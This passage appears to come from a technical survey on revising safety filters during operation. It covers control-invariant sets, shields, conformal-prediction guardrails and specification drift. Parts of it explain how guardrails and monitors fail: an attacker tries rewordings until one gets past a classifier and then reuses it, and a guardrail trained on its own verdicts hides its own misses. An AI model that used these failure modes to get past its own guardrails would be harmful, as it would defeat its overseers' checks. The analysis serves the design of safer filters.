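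If S_new is the viability kernel, it is also necessary that the state at T lie in S_new. Suppose the state at T were outside S_new but some controller could still guarantee compliance forever. Adding every state reachable from there under that controller to S_new would give a larger control invariant set, which contradicts the fact that the viability kernel is the largest.

If S_new contains S_old, any moment will do, because the old filter has kept the system in S_old and therefore in S_new.

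### A car that cannot comply

Suppose the car is 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s when the revision takes effect. The old constraint required 10 metres, so the car had a metre to spare, but the new one requires 12. Even with the brakes fully on, which is the best any filter could do, the car crosses the 2-metre line at about 3.2 m/s and stops 1 metre from the wall. If the revision had arrived a tenth of a second earlier, the car would have been 12 metres away and could have complied.

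The new filter may also behave unpredictably in this state. A filter based on a barrier function searches for an input that raises a negative margin. The car's margin under the new constraint is −1 metre, and even full braking only keeps it constant, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The car's behaviour then depends on how the programmers handled that error.

One remedy is to delay activating the new filter and keep the old one until the state lies in both the old safe set and S_new. This meets the changeover condition, but the wait may never end. The car can't enter S_new on this approach to the wall, because full braking keeps its margin constant and gentler braking reduces it. Delay works better for machines that regularly return to a state in both sets, such as being parked at a depot.

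A fallback manoeuvre can end the wait. The car brakes to a stop 1 metre from the wall, reverses 1 metre, and only then switches to the new filter. It obeys the old constraint throughout and the new one from the end of the manoeuvre. Engineers have to prove that the manoeuvre stays within S_old and ends in S_new from every state in which it might begin. For this car, they would have to show that there is always room to reverse.

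During the transition, the filter can treat the old constraint as hard and the new one as soft. The usual way to soften a constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0, described by Schoellig and colleagues, is to replace it with g(x, u) ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0 is the permitted violation, and add a penalty for ε to the objective. In convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the original constraint is violated only when it cannot be satisfied. With a strong penalty, the filter would brake fully at once, and the car would stop 1 metre closer to the wall than the new constraint allows. The old filter alone would let the car use up its spare metre and stop at the wall.

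Whether delay is acceptable depends on why the constraint changed. If people decided they want more clearance, the old filter still prevents collisions while the car waits. But if the revision corrects the braking figure from 5 to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, and braking from 11 metres it will hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s. The old proof was already wrong about this car, so keeping the old filter would only delay the braking and make the crash worse.

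Guardrails that check each message separately mostly avoid the problem, because they can block the next message whatever came before it. An agent in the middle of a task may not be able to stop safely. For example, an agent might have moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when the company forbids splitting them between two databases. Stopping would leave the records split, so the rule should take effect only after the agent finishes the move or reverses it.

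### Revisions that enlarge or shrink the safe set

The table shows what several revisions mean for the car at 10 m/s. The original constraint requires 10 metres.

| Revision | Distance needed | Car 11 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Better tyres, braking at 8 m/s² | 6.25 m | Can comply |
| 2 metres of clearance | 12 m | Can't comply |
| Braking figure corrected to 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | Can't comply |
| Better tyres and 2 metres of clearance | 8.25 m | Can comply |

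The last revision enlarges the original safe set above about 7.3 m/s and shrinks it below that speed. A car moving at 5 m/s, 3 metres from the wall, was safe under the original constraint, which required 2.5 metres, but is unsafe under the revised one, which requires about 3.6. Engineers therefore can't assume that a revision is harmless just because it is more permissive on average.

In February 2026, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, presented methods for recomputing a safe set while a robot is moving. A value function h gives each state a safety margin, and the filter treats states with h ≥ 0 as safe. Their method RefineCBF starts from a rough version of h, which may come from a learned filter or from the situation before the change. It then repeatedly updates every point on a grid of states:

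h_new(x) = min{ ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ · H(x) }.

ℓ(x) is the margin by which the state x itself satisfies the constraint, and Δ is a short time step. H(x) is the best rate of change of h that the controls can achieve against the worst disturbance. If an obstacle appears, ℓ immediately drops there, and repeated updates spread the lower values to states from which the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle. If the updates converge, the resulting set is control invariant and contains no forbidden states.

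Tonkens and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. Stronger controls, weaker disturbances or fewer forbidden states enlarge the true safe set, so the current filter remains safe and is at worst too cautious. Weaker controls, stronger disturbances or new obstacles shrink it, so the current filter may label unsafe states as safe. RefineCBF provides no guarantee during the second kind of change.

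A more cautious version begins with a retraction phase that replaces H(x) with min{0, H(x)}, so that values can only fall. Once the values settle, the remaining set is control invariant, and the method lets the set expand again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the set of states wrongly labelled safe never grows from one iteration to the next. This makes the labels more accurate, but the robot may already be in a mislabelled state, like the car at 11 metres. They acknowledge this and suggest sending the robot towards the nearest state in the current safe set. They also suggest tightening the filter's condition, although the controls may be too weak to satisfy the tighter condition.

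The faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only the states near the boundary. It finds the largest control invariant set within the region that the initial function labels safe. This suits learned constraints, because a fitted network's safe region will rarely be exactly control invariant. The patch helps the system obey the fitted constraint, but if that constraint omits a hazard that nothing else in the system represents, the patched set can omit it too.

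### Recomputing the safe set on real robots

Tonkens and colleagues tested the recomputation on a wheeled robot and a small drone. In each test, they compared RefineCBF with a version that ignored changes after the start.

| Change during the run | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|
| A block falls across the wheeled robot's path | Avoided the block | Hit the block |
| The drone discovers a hidden obstacle | Safe in 10 of 10 runs | Collided in 10 of 10 |
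| A fan blows the drone sideways in a narrow passage | Safe in 9 of 10 runs | Collided in 10 of 10 |

The falling-block result was consistent over five trials. In the hidden-obstacle test, the value function settled again in under 2 seconds. The filter made 50 decisions per second, but the value function was updated only two to five times per second, so the filter made 10 to 25 decisions with each version. The robots stayed safe in these tests because they detected the changes early enough, but the theory doesn't guarantee early detection.

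Sensing was also easier in the tests than it would be in service. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, and the researchers simulated the robots' obstacle and wind sensors. They had also measured the fan's effect beforehand. The method requires a known model of the dynamics. The researchers have used it during operation only on systems with up to four state variables, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

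In a simulation with several obstacles, recomputing the safe set from scratch was too slow to prevent collisions. HJ-Patch was safe in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. The filter cannot enforce a new constraint until it receives the new value function, and logs from the tenth run recorded delays in sending it that may have caused the collision.

In the same simulation, keeping the old filter and adding a separate one for each new obstacle also led to collisions, because two control invariant sets can overlap in states where no single action keeps the system in both. Separate safety proofs for two constraints therefore don't guarantee that the system can satisfy both at once. For example, a car may have to brake fully to avoid hitting a wall but brake less hard to avoid being hit from behind.

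### One filter for many constraints

Engineers can avoid recomputing the filter at each revision by training it for many constraints in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that work from camera images. The user sets the constraint by giving the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets on one part of a table, and changes it by supplying another picture.

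The system uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. A second network, trained on labelled examples, converts the numbers so that states are similar when they match in ways that matter for safety, such as the positions of the objects. A state counts as a failure if it is similar enough to the user's picture.

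During training, the system repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data and treats it as the forbidden outcome, z_c. It learns a value function V(z; z_c), which estimates how close the robot will come to z_c from the state z even if it does its best to avoid z_c. During operation, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and overrides the action if V for that state is at or below a threshold.

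Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold using pairs of images that people consider the same failure. They choose it so that, on average, the similarity measure matches at least a chosen share of such pairs. This guarantee, of a kind explained in the next section, covers the similarity measure but not V, the value function that the system learns by trial and error. They prove that the same threshold would also work for a perfect value function, and they assume that the errors in the learned one are small.

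The first test of AnySafe used a simulated car that could steer but not brake. In runs from 250 starting states where staying safe was possible, AnySafe kept the car out of the forbidden region 92.4% of the time. A filter trained for one fixed region succeeded in four fewer runs (90.8%). Without the network that adjusts the similarity measure, AnySafe's success rate fell to 83.6%. The flexibility therefore caused little if any loss of safety in this test, but the car still entered the forbidden region from about one in 13 of the starting states.

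Agrawal and colleagues also used AnySafe on a robot arm that swept small objects across a table. They compared it with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. Given a picture of a region between two of those regions, only AnySafe identified the danger. In 30 replayed sweeps with various constraints, the objects spent less than 2% of the time closer to the forbidden arrangement than the threshold allowed.

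Constraints can only be specified with the kind of images that the world model saw in training, so a new type of hazard would still require new data and retraining. The changeover condition also still applies when the image changes, because the arm may be unable to stop the sweets if they are already sliding into the newly forbidden region.

### Updates that carry their proofs with them

Other methods maintain a formal proof by restricting which changes can occur. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a model that contains equations for the physical system, a control program, a safety property and a proof that a computer can check. A *verification-preserving model update* changes the model and produces a matching proof.

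The simplest update inserts a measured braking force into both the control program and the proof. Another adds a disturbance to the equations, makes the control program more conservative to allow for it, and amends the proof. Computing new proofs takes time, so Fulton and Platzer recommend preparing the updates before the system enters service. This gives the system a collection of candidate models, each with its own proof.

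During operation, the system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and discards a model when its predictions conflict with what happens. Suppose the car's candidate models assume braking of 2.5, 5 and 8 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car initially keeps 20 metres from the wall. If full braking then slows it at 5 m/s², the system discards the other two models and the required distance falls to 10 metres. Discarding models can only add permitted actions, so these changes never leave the car unable to comply. The learner can also prefer safe actions that help distinguish the remaining models.

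Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the initial models is accurate and every state has at least one action that is safe under all remaining models. The second condition is necessary because separate proofs for each model don't ensure that any single action is safe under all of them, as when there are two obstacles. The method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes of a simulation of adaptive cruise control in which an unknown factor altered the car's acceleration. An earlier method that allowed for model errors but gave no proof in such cases had 204 more crashes.

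The safety property and the list of candidate models have to be fixed in advance. If the brakes can achieve only 2 m/s², none of the three models is accurate and the theorem doesn't apply. Similarly, if wear later weakens the brakes to 2.5 m/s², the system will already have discarded the model that matches them.

Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that restores the full list of models when the system begins a new subtask, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after a junction. This design builds in the changeover condition by requiring every state in which one subtask can end to be a safe starting state for the next.

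### Shields that become more permissive

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of models with a single model that contains unknown quantities. A shield is a safety filter derived from a formal specification. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a certain point, but its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the driver can command braking of up to B, the guaranteed braking rate is

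(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 5 m/s², the bound on θ is 0.6 and the bound on φ is 0.5 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is then 2.5 m/s², and the train needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9, the guaranteed braking rate rises to 4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 12.5 metres.

The bounds are variables in the proof, so engineers don't need a new proof when the numbers change. They must still prove that tighter bounds can only enlarge the control invariant set. Feng and colleagues explain that new knowledge must never turn a state considered safe into one considered unsafe. Every update therefore satisfies the changeover condition.

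Measurements are noisy, so any bound may be wrong. The designers set a total failure probability in advance, such as one in a million, and each statistical update uses up part of it. When too little is left, the shield stops making such updates but keeps the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever violating the safety condition is no higher than this total if the model's assumptions hold.

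Giving an update a smaller share of the total allowed failure probability makes the new bound more cautious, but averaging more measurements compensates. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 m/s² and a failure probability of one in a million, a bound from a single measurement needs a safety margin of about 2.4 m/s². Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to about 0.24 m/s². The learner can choose how to weight the measurements, but it must do so without using their values, and it can't reuse the measurements in later decisions. Otherwise it could keep only the readings that happened to overstate how well the brakes work.

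The form of the model, the noise distribution, a formula for the control invariant set, the failure budget and the safety condition must all be fixed in advance. The model's description of the unknown quantities must also remain accurate. If the brakes wear, a bound that was correct last month may be wrong today, and the shield cannot loosen it.

For agents that train in many environments, Feng and colleagues reset the bounds and the budget at the start of each episode. A reset usually shrinks the safe set, so each episode has to start in a state that is safe under the initial, cautious bounds. The risks add up across episodes, so a budget of one in a million per episode gives a bound of one in a thousand for 1,000 episodes.

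### Repairing a specification whose assumptions failed

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that repairs a specification when the environment violates one of its assumptions. The specifications have the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". In one example, a controller must run a mine's pump when the water is high but keep it off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

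A monitor detects the violation and pauses the agent. The method first weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, then checks whether any controller can still provide all the guarantees. If not, it weakens the guarantees too. For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

In simulation, the shield rebuilt from the repaired specification satisfied the repaired guarantees in every test run, while a shield enforcing the original rules failed in all of them. Results were similar in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped some requirements to reach divers.

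The paper proves that the repaired specification is consistent with what happened and that some controller can satisfy it. It then concludes that the current state lies in the new *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can still meet its specification, which would satisfy the changeover condition. But these two properties don't prove that conclusion, because weaker assumptions allow the environment to do more, which can shrink the winning region.

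Suppose the submarine is ten steps below the surface with 15 units of oxygen when consumption doubles from one unit per step to two. It now needs 20 units to surface. A controller that stays in shallower water could satisfy the repaired specification from the start of the game, but this submarine is already too deep for its remaining oxygen. The only way to include its current state in the winning region is to weaken the oxygen guarantee.

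An expert has to write the initial specification and describe the system with a finite set of discrete conditions, such as "water high" or "methane present". A repair can only weaken the rules about these conditions. The repaired mine controller, for example, may let the water rise while methane is present, even if the people responsible wouldn't accept that. The method can't add a prohibition, so it couldn't introduce the car's 2-metre clearance.

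## What can a statistical guarantee promise when the data change?

The safety proofs in the previous section start from equations for brakes, trains or pumps, but nobody has such equations for a stream of chat messages. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that use a record of past errors to bound future ones. It needs no model of the system and doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate. In its basic form, it assumes only that future cases resemble past ones in a specific sense.

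### A threshold from 99 harmful messages

Suppose engineers set a guardrail's threshold by scoring 99 harmful messages that they did not use in training. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The guardrail then misses a new harmful message only if the message scores below the threshold.

If nothing distinguishes the new message from the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only lower this figure. In general, if the threshold is the k-th lowest of m scores,

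P(the guardrail misses a new harmful case) ≤ k/(m + 1).

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that such a guarantee holds however bad the underlying model is, but that the quality of the scores determines whether the result is useful. If the guardrail's scores were random, this threshold would still catch about 95% of harmful messages, but it would also block about 95% of harmless ones.

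The formula requires at least 19 harmful examples to guarantee a 5% miss rate, and at least 999 to guarantee a rate of one in a thousand. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to driver warnings and robotic grasping. The paper proves that a warning system that uses only the order of the scores can't guarantee a miss rate of ε from m unsafe examples unless its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (m + 1)ε. With nine examples and a guaranteed miss rate of 5%, the system would give a warning in at least half of all safe situations. Most of the paper's experiments used about 50 unsafe examples.

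Engineers can also calibrate on harmless cases, which limits false alarms instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied this to classifiers that screen email. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the miss rate rose from 6.2% to 12.5%.

The 5% in the first example is an average over all the sets of 99 messages the engineers might have collected. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the distribution of the true miss rate for a particular set. In this example it is Beta(5, 95), so there is a 44% chance that the true miss rate is above 5% and about a 5% chance that it is above 9%. A larger calibration set narrows this distribution.

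### What breaks exchangeability

The ranking argument requires the 99 old messages and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. Once a safety filter is in service, the condition can fail in several ways.

A statistical guarantee may not hold for new kinds of input. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict chronic kidney disease. The researchers calibrated each model to include the right answer in its prediction 90% of the time. Four of the five met this target on patients from the original data set, but the figures fell to between 21% and 25% on patients from another database. The calibration procedure was the same in both tests, and nothing in its output would have warned a doctor about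 the change.

An attacker can adapt to the guardrail. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting past it. An attacker who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording, and the guardrail will miss it every time. These later messages are not exchangeable with the calibration set, because the attacker chose them for their low scores.

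A threshold of 0.6 is meaningful only for the classifier that produced the scores, so revising the classifier can invalidate it. Suppose the old version gave 95% of harmful messages a score of at least 0.6, while the new version spreads its scores for harmful messages evenly between 0.4 and 1. With the old threshold, the new version misses a third of harmful messages, even if it separates them from harmless ones better than the old version did.

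*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) bounds how much coverage can fall when a threshold is reused after a model update. If the target is 95% and training errors account for shortfalls of 1 percentage point in the old model and 2 in the new one, the threshold still covers at least 92% of cases. The bound assumes the same correct answers for both models, so it doesn't apply to a revision that changes what counts as harmful.

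Recalibration restores the guarantee. The engineers score the harmful examples with the new version and choose a new threshold, but they must leave out any examples they used to train that version. This causes a conflict in the revision loop, because the messages the old version missed are useful for both training and calibration. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) uses each new example first to calibrate the existing model and then to train the next one. When the method compares a new case with an old example, it scores both with the same version of the model.

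A safety filter's own actions can change the data. Tabbara and colleagues calibrated a filter for a simulated car using states the car visited under one switching threshold. Calibration then changed the threshold, so the car visited different states. Other road users can also react to a new driving policy. In a car-and-pedestrian simulation in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a method that only recalibrated after each policy update fell short of its 90% target in the early rounds. A version that added a margin for the effect of the update stayed on target.

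### An error target that moves

Without exchangeability, no useful guarantee for the next decision is possible, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) therefore aims to control the average error rate over time.

Before each decision t, their method computes a cautious bound, for example that the car will be at least 3 metres from the wall after its next action. It then observes the result and sets err_t to 1 if the result was worse than the bound and to 0 otherwise. A running error target α_t determines how cautious the bound is. The method chooses a bound that a share α_t of its past prediction errors would have broken. After each decision it updates the target:

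α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the long-run error rate the engineers want, and λ is a step size. Suppose α is 1%, λ is 0.005 and the target starts at 1%. Each correct bound raises the target by 0.00005, and each error lowers it by 0.00495, so one error cancels 99 correct bounds. Three errors in a row push the target below zero. The bound then becomes infinitely cautious, and a filter that relies on it has to use its fallback until the target is positive again, about 100 decisions later.

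The proof of the long-run rate uses only arithmetic. When the target is below zero, the bound can't fail, so the target must rise. When the target is above one, the bound always fails, so the target must fall. Each step changes it by less than λ, so it always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + λ · (αT − number of errors in T decisions).

Because the left side stays within a fixed range, the number of errors can't be far from αT. Rearranging shows that the average error rate over T decisions differs from α by at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + λ)/(λT). The argument doesn't depend on where the data come from. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that even a malicious adversary could choose them.

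Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility with a target of 90% correct predictions. They show four stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, for which a method with a fixed target clearly failed while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. They measured the rate of correct predictions over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so even the "local" rates are long averages.

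### Ten thousand permitted errors

A 1% error rate permits 10,000 errors in a million decisions. The rate by itself doesn't restrict when they happen, so all 10,000 could occur in a row.

The update rule is somewhat stricter. With the settings above, the number of errors never differs from 1% of the decisions by more than 199, so there are between 9,801 and 10,199 errors in the first million. But the rule also loosens the bound when errors are rare. After about 19,800 decisions without an error, the target has risen from 1% to 100%, and about 200 errors in a row can then follow before the target drops below zero. A filter that makes 50 decisions a second can therefore go six or seven minutes without an error and then err continuously for four seconds, which is more than twice as long as the braking car in the first section takes to hit the wall.

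A larger step size shortens these runs but makes the filter alternate more sharply between strict and lax. The guarantee is also weak early on, since the same settings permit an error rate of almost 21% over the first thousand decisions.

Bounds can also have the correct average error rate without being informative. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) describes a predictor that ignores its input and randomly outputs either the set of all possible answers or an empty set. If it outputs the empty set 1% of the time, its long-run error rate is exactly 1%.

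Controlling the average too tightly also makes individual bounds less accurate. Even a perfectly calibrated filter with a 1% error rate has random variation in its error count, with a standard deviation of about 100 in a million decisions and about 1,000 in 100 million. A rule that keeps the count within 199 of its target forever must eventually hold it closer than chance would, by making some bounds stricter or looser than they should be.

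Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that an algorithm that controls long-run error too tightly must be less accurate than ordinary conformal calibration when the data are independent draws from one source. They require the error rate after T steps to stay within κT^(−β) of its target, whatever the data, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. For β up to 1/2, an algorithm can meet this requirement and still match ordinary calibration's accuracy on independent draws, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can do both for larger β, and the update rule with a fixed step size has β = 1. Their own algorithm uses ordinary calibration and overrides it only when the long-run bound would otherwise fail.

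All of this assumes that the system gets feedback after each decision on whether it made an error. A robot can measure its distance from the wall a moment later, but a guardrail gets no feedback on which of the messages it let through were harmful. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume full feedback. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) needs only a correct label with a fixed probability at each step. A deployer could provide these labels by having reviewers check a random sample of traffic.

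### Adaptive thresholds for learned safety filters

In April 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applied the update rule to robots that work from camera images. The method, ACoFi, adjusts the point at which a learned fallback takes over from the ordinary task controller.

Like AnySafe, it uses a learned value function, here V(y), the estimated safety margin that the system can keep from state y. A related function Q(y, u) gives the estimate for taking action u first. After the action, the filter observes the next state and computes a revised estimate,

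R_t = (1 − γ) l(y_t) + γ min{ l(y_t), V(y_{t+1}) },

where l(y) is the current distance from failure and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The score is the amount by which the first estimate was too optimistic, max{Q − R_t, 0}. ACoFi keeps all past scores and computes an allowance q, which a share α_t of them exceed. The task controller may act only if

Q(y, u) > q + γε + (1 − γ) l(y),

where ε is a safety margin that the engineers choose. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and an obstacle 2 units away, an action needs a value above 0.138 if past estimates were accurate and q is zero. If q rises to 0.5, the action needs 0.638. An action with an estimated value of 0.4 would pass in the first case, while in the second the fallback would take over.

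The theorem states that, in the long run, the learned value of the next state is at least as high as the filter's lower bound on a share 1 − α of all steps. The task controller's actions therefore bring the learned value below ε on at most a share α of all steps. The paper also applies this limit to the task controller's steps alone, but that doesn't follow. If α is 20% and the task controller acts on half of the steps, up to 40% of its actions could bring the learned value below ε.

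The first experiment used a simulated car that had learned to drive at constant speed. The researchers then varied its speed and steering at random, with α set to 20%. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of roughly 600, on which the learned value was below the margin.

| Conditions | Task controller alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
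| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In the second experiment, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Over 1,000 steps, the learned value was below the margin on 287 steps with no filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 36 with ACoFi at α = 20%. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached, from about 5.9 per run to about 1.2.

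These figures count low values of V, not collisions with obstacles. The theorem has the same limitation, because it compares one output of the learned function with another. If V assigns a high value to a state where a crash is certain, entering that state doesn't count as a violation. The function l determines what V treats as a failure, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that l omits.

The paper replies that crossing the margin need not lead to failure. V only approximates how well the fallback will do, and one camera image can correspond to several real situations, so the system may recover from a state with a negative value. This is correct, but for the same reasons a positive value doesn't ensure safety. The paper's practical argument also depends on the assumption that errors in V during operation tend to accompany real changes in safety.

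Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case where this assumption fails. They trained filters on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where it travelled 1.5 times as fast. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because V and the revised estimate R came from the same faulty model and agreed. The threshold therefore didn't adapt, and the car crashed.

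A score of zero also makes ACoFi less cautious. With the settings in its experiments, 80 steps without an error raise the target from 20% to 100%, at which point the allowance q falls to zero.

Cao and Bansal's alternative measures the distance between the state the model predicted and the state it infers from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the predicted state. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply and the filter steered away in time. They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that carried a tomato in a dustpan and had to drop it into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

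Cao and Bansal's theorem also covers only part of the problem, the prediction error. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that this error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps in the long run, provided new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. They acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee. V can still be wrong inside the radius, for instance if nobody labelled a certain kind of failure.

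### One decision, a long average or a whole run

The guarantees differ in what they count as a failure and in what they assume.

| Guarantee | Promise | Assumption | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | Each new case has an error probability of at most α | Case exchangeable with the calibration data | Errors that happen together |
| Average over time | A share of about α of all decisions are errors | Feedback after decisions | Errors at the worst moments |
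| Whole run | A run contains any error with probability at most α | Runs exchangeable with past runs | Many failures if there are many runs |

Luo and colleagues compare a driver with a fleet operator. A driver who will face at most one dangerous situation cares only about the chance that the warning fails then. An operator with 1,000 cars also has to consider whether the warnings fail together. If each warning has a 5% chance of failing, the failures may be spread out, or all the warnings may fail at once on one occasion in 20. The guarantee for a single decision holds in either case. In two sets of real driving data, they found that the failures were not highly correlated.

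Small error rates also compound over a run, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation in the first section. With an independent 1% chance of error per step, only 13% of 200-step runs have no errors. *ENCP* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by written directions, therefore calibrates on the worst step of each past run. This gives a guarantee for the whole run even if its steps depend on one another, and the guarantee for the average step follows from it. A guarantee for the average step doesn't ensure one for the whole run, since a 1% average error rate could mean one error in every 100-step run. The whole-run guarantee failed in buildings that were not in the calibration data.

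Tabbara and colleagues certify a filter by testing it on complete runs. If k of N independent runs fail, their formula assigns a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution to the probability of a safe run. Two failures in 50 runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 12%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. Runs completed before a revision do not count toward certifying the revised filter.

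Experiments by Tabbara and colleagues also show why testing the final filter matters. They trained five filters for a car overtaking on a highway, and calibration made one of them much more cautious than the others. That filter had violations in 22% of 50 runs, compared with 2% for the best one. They suggest that it switched to its fallback so early that the fallback had to act in situations it had not been trained for.

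The whole-run guarantee suits irreversible harm, provided that the run covers the entire period in which the harm could occur. A guarantee on the average over time suits errors that people can correct, such as an unnecessary stop, but it is a poor fit for irreversible harm because later good decisions can't undo a catastrophe.

Even if the average risk per step falls to zero, catastrophe can become nearly certain over time. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The average chance per step approaches zero, but the probability of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is 1/(T + 1), which is 1% after 99 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total risk beyond that of a human mentor to go to zero.

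Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when a learner can meet such a standard. The learner may ask the mentor what to do, and it tries to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, some algorithm can make both the extra risk and the share of steps that require help approach zero.

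## How does a learned specification drift from what people intended, and how is this noticed?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the labels are correct and the policy is fixed, but both can change once the system is in use. *Specification drift* is a growing gap between the fitted constraint and the intended one. Engineers can measure this gap as the share of current traffic on which the two constraints disagree. It can grow because the inputs change, people change their minds about what to forbid, the filter's decisions shape the data it learns from, or the feedback is wrong or hostile.

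### New inputs and new criteria

A change in inputs can make a learned constraint disagree with the intended one more often, even if both constraints stay the same. Suppose a guardrail disagrees with the intended constraint on 30% of requests about gambling and 1% of all other requests. If gambling grows from 1% to 10% of traffic, the overall disagreement rate rises from 1.3% to 3.9%.

The intended constraint can change too, sometimes because of the labelling itself. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners building automatic checks for a language model that extracted names from tweets. The participants marked the model's outputs as good or bad, and a tool chose the checks that best matched their marks. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing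 criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output containing something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

One participant in a study by Shankar and colleagues twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. The researchers call the underlying problem *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so replacing the model could change the criteria again. The study was small and concerned the quality of outputs rather than their safety. However, people who label harmful content also meet cases that their written policy doesn't resolve.

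A data set mixes standards when reviewers change their rules while labelling it. If they relax a rule halfway through 1,000 examples, and the old and new versions give different labels in 10% of cases, about 50 of the first 500 labels will contradict what the reviewers now want. A classifier fitted to all 1,000 examples will learn a blend of the two rules.

### When verdicts become labels

Suppose 1,000 requests of a new kind reach a guardrail, and 20 of them (2%) are harmful. The guardrail's training data contained nothing similar, and it blocks 400 of the requests more or less at random. About 8 of the blocked requests and about 12 of the 600 allowed requests are harmful, so the guardrail's miss rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 40%.

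If the operators use these verdicts as labels for the next version, the training data will contain 400 "harmful" examples, about 392 of which are harmless. The 12 harmful requests that got through will count as harmless. Measured against these labels, the guardrail has made no errors, and a new version that repeats all its mistakes will get a perfect score.

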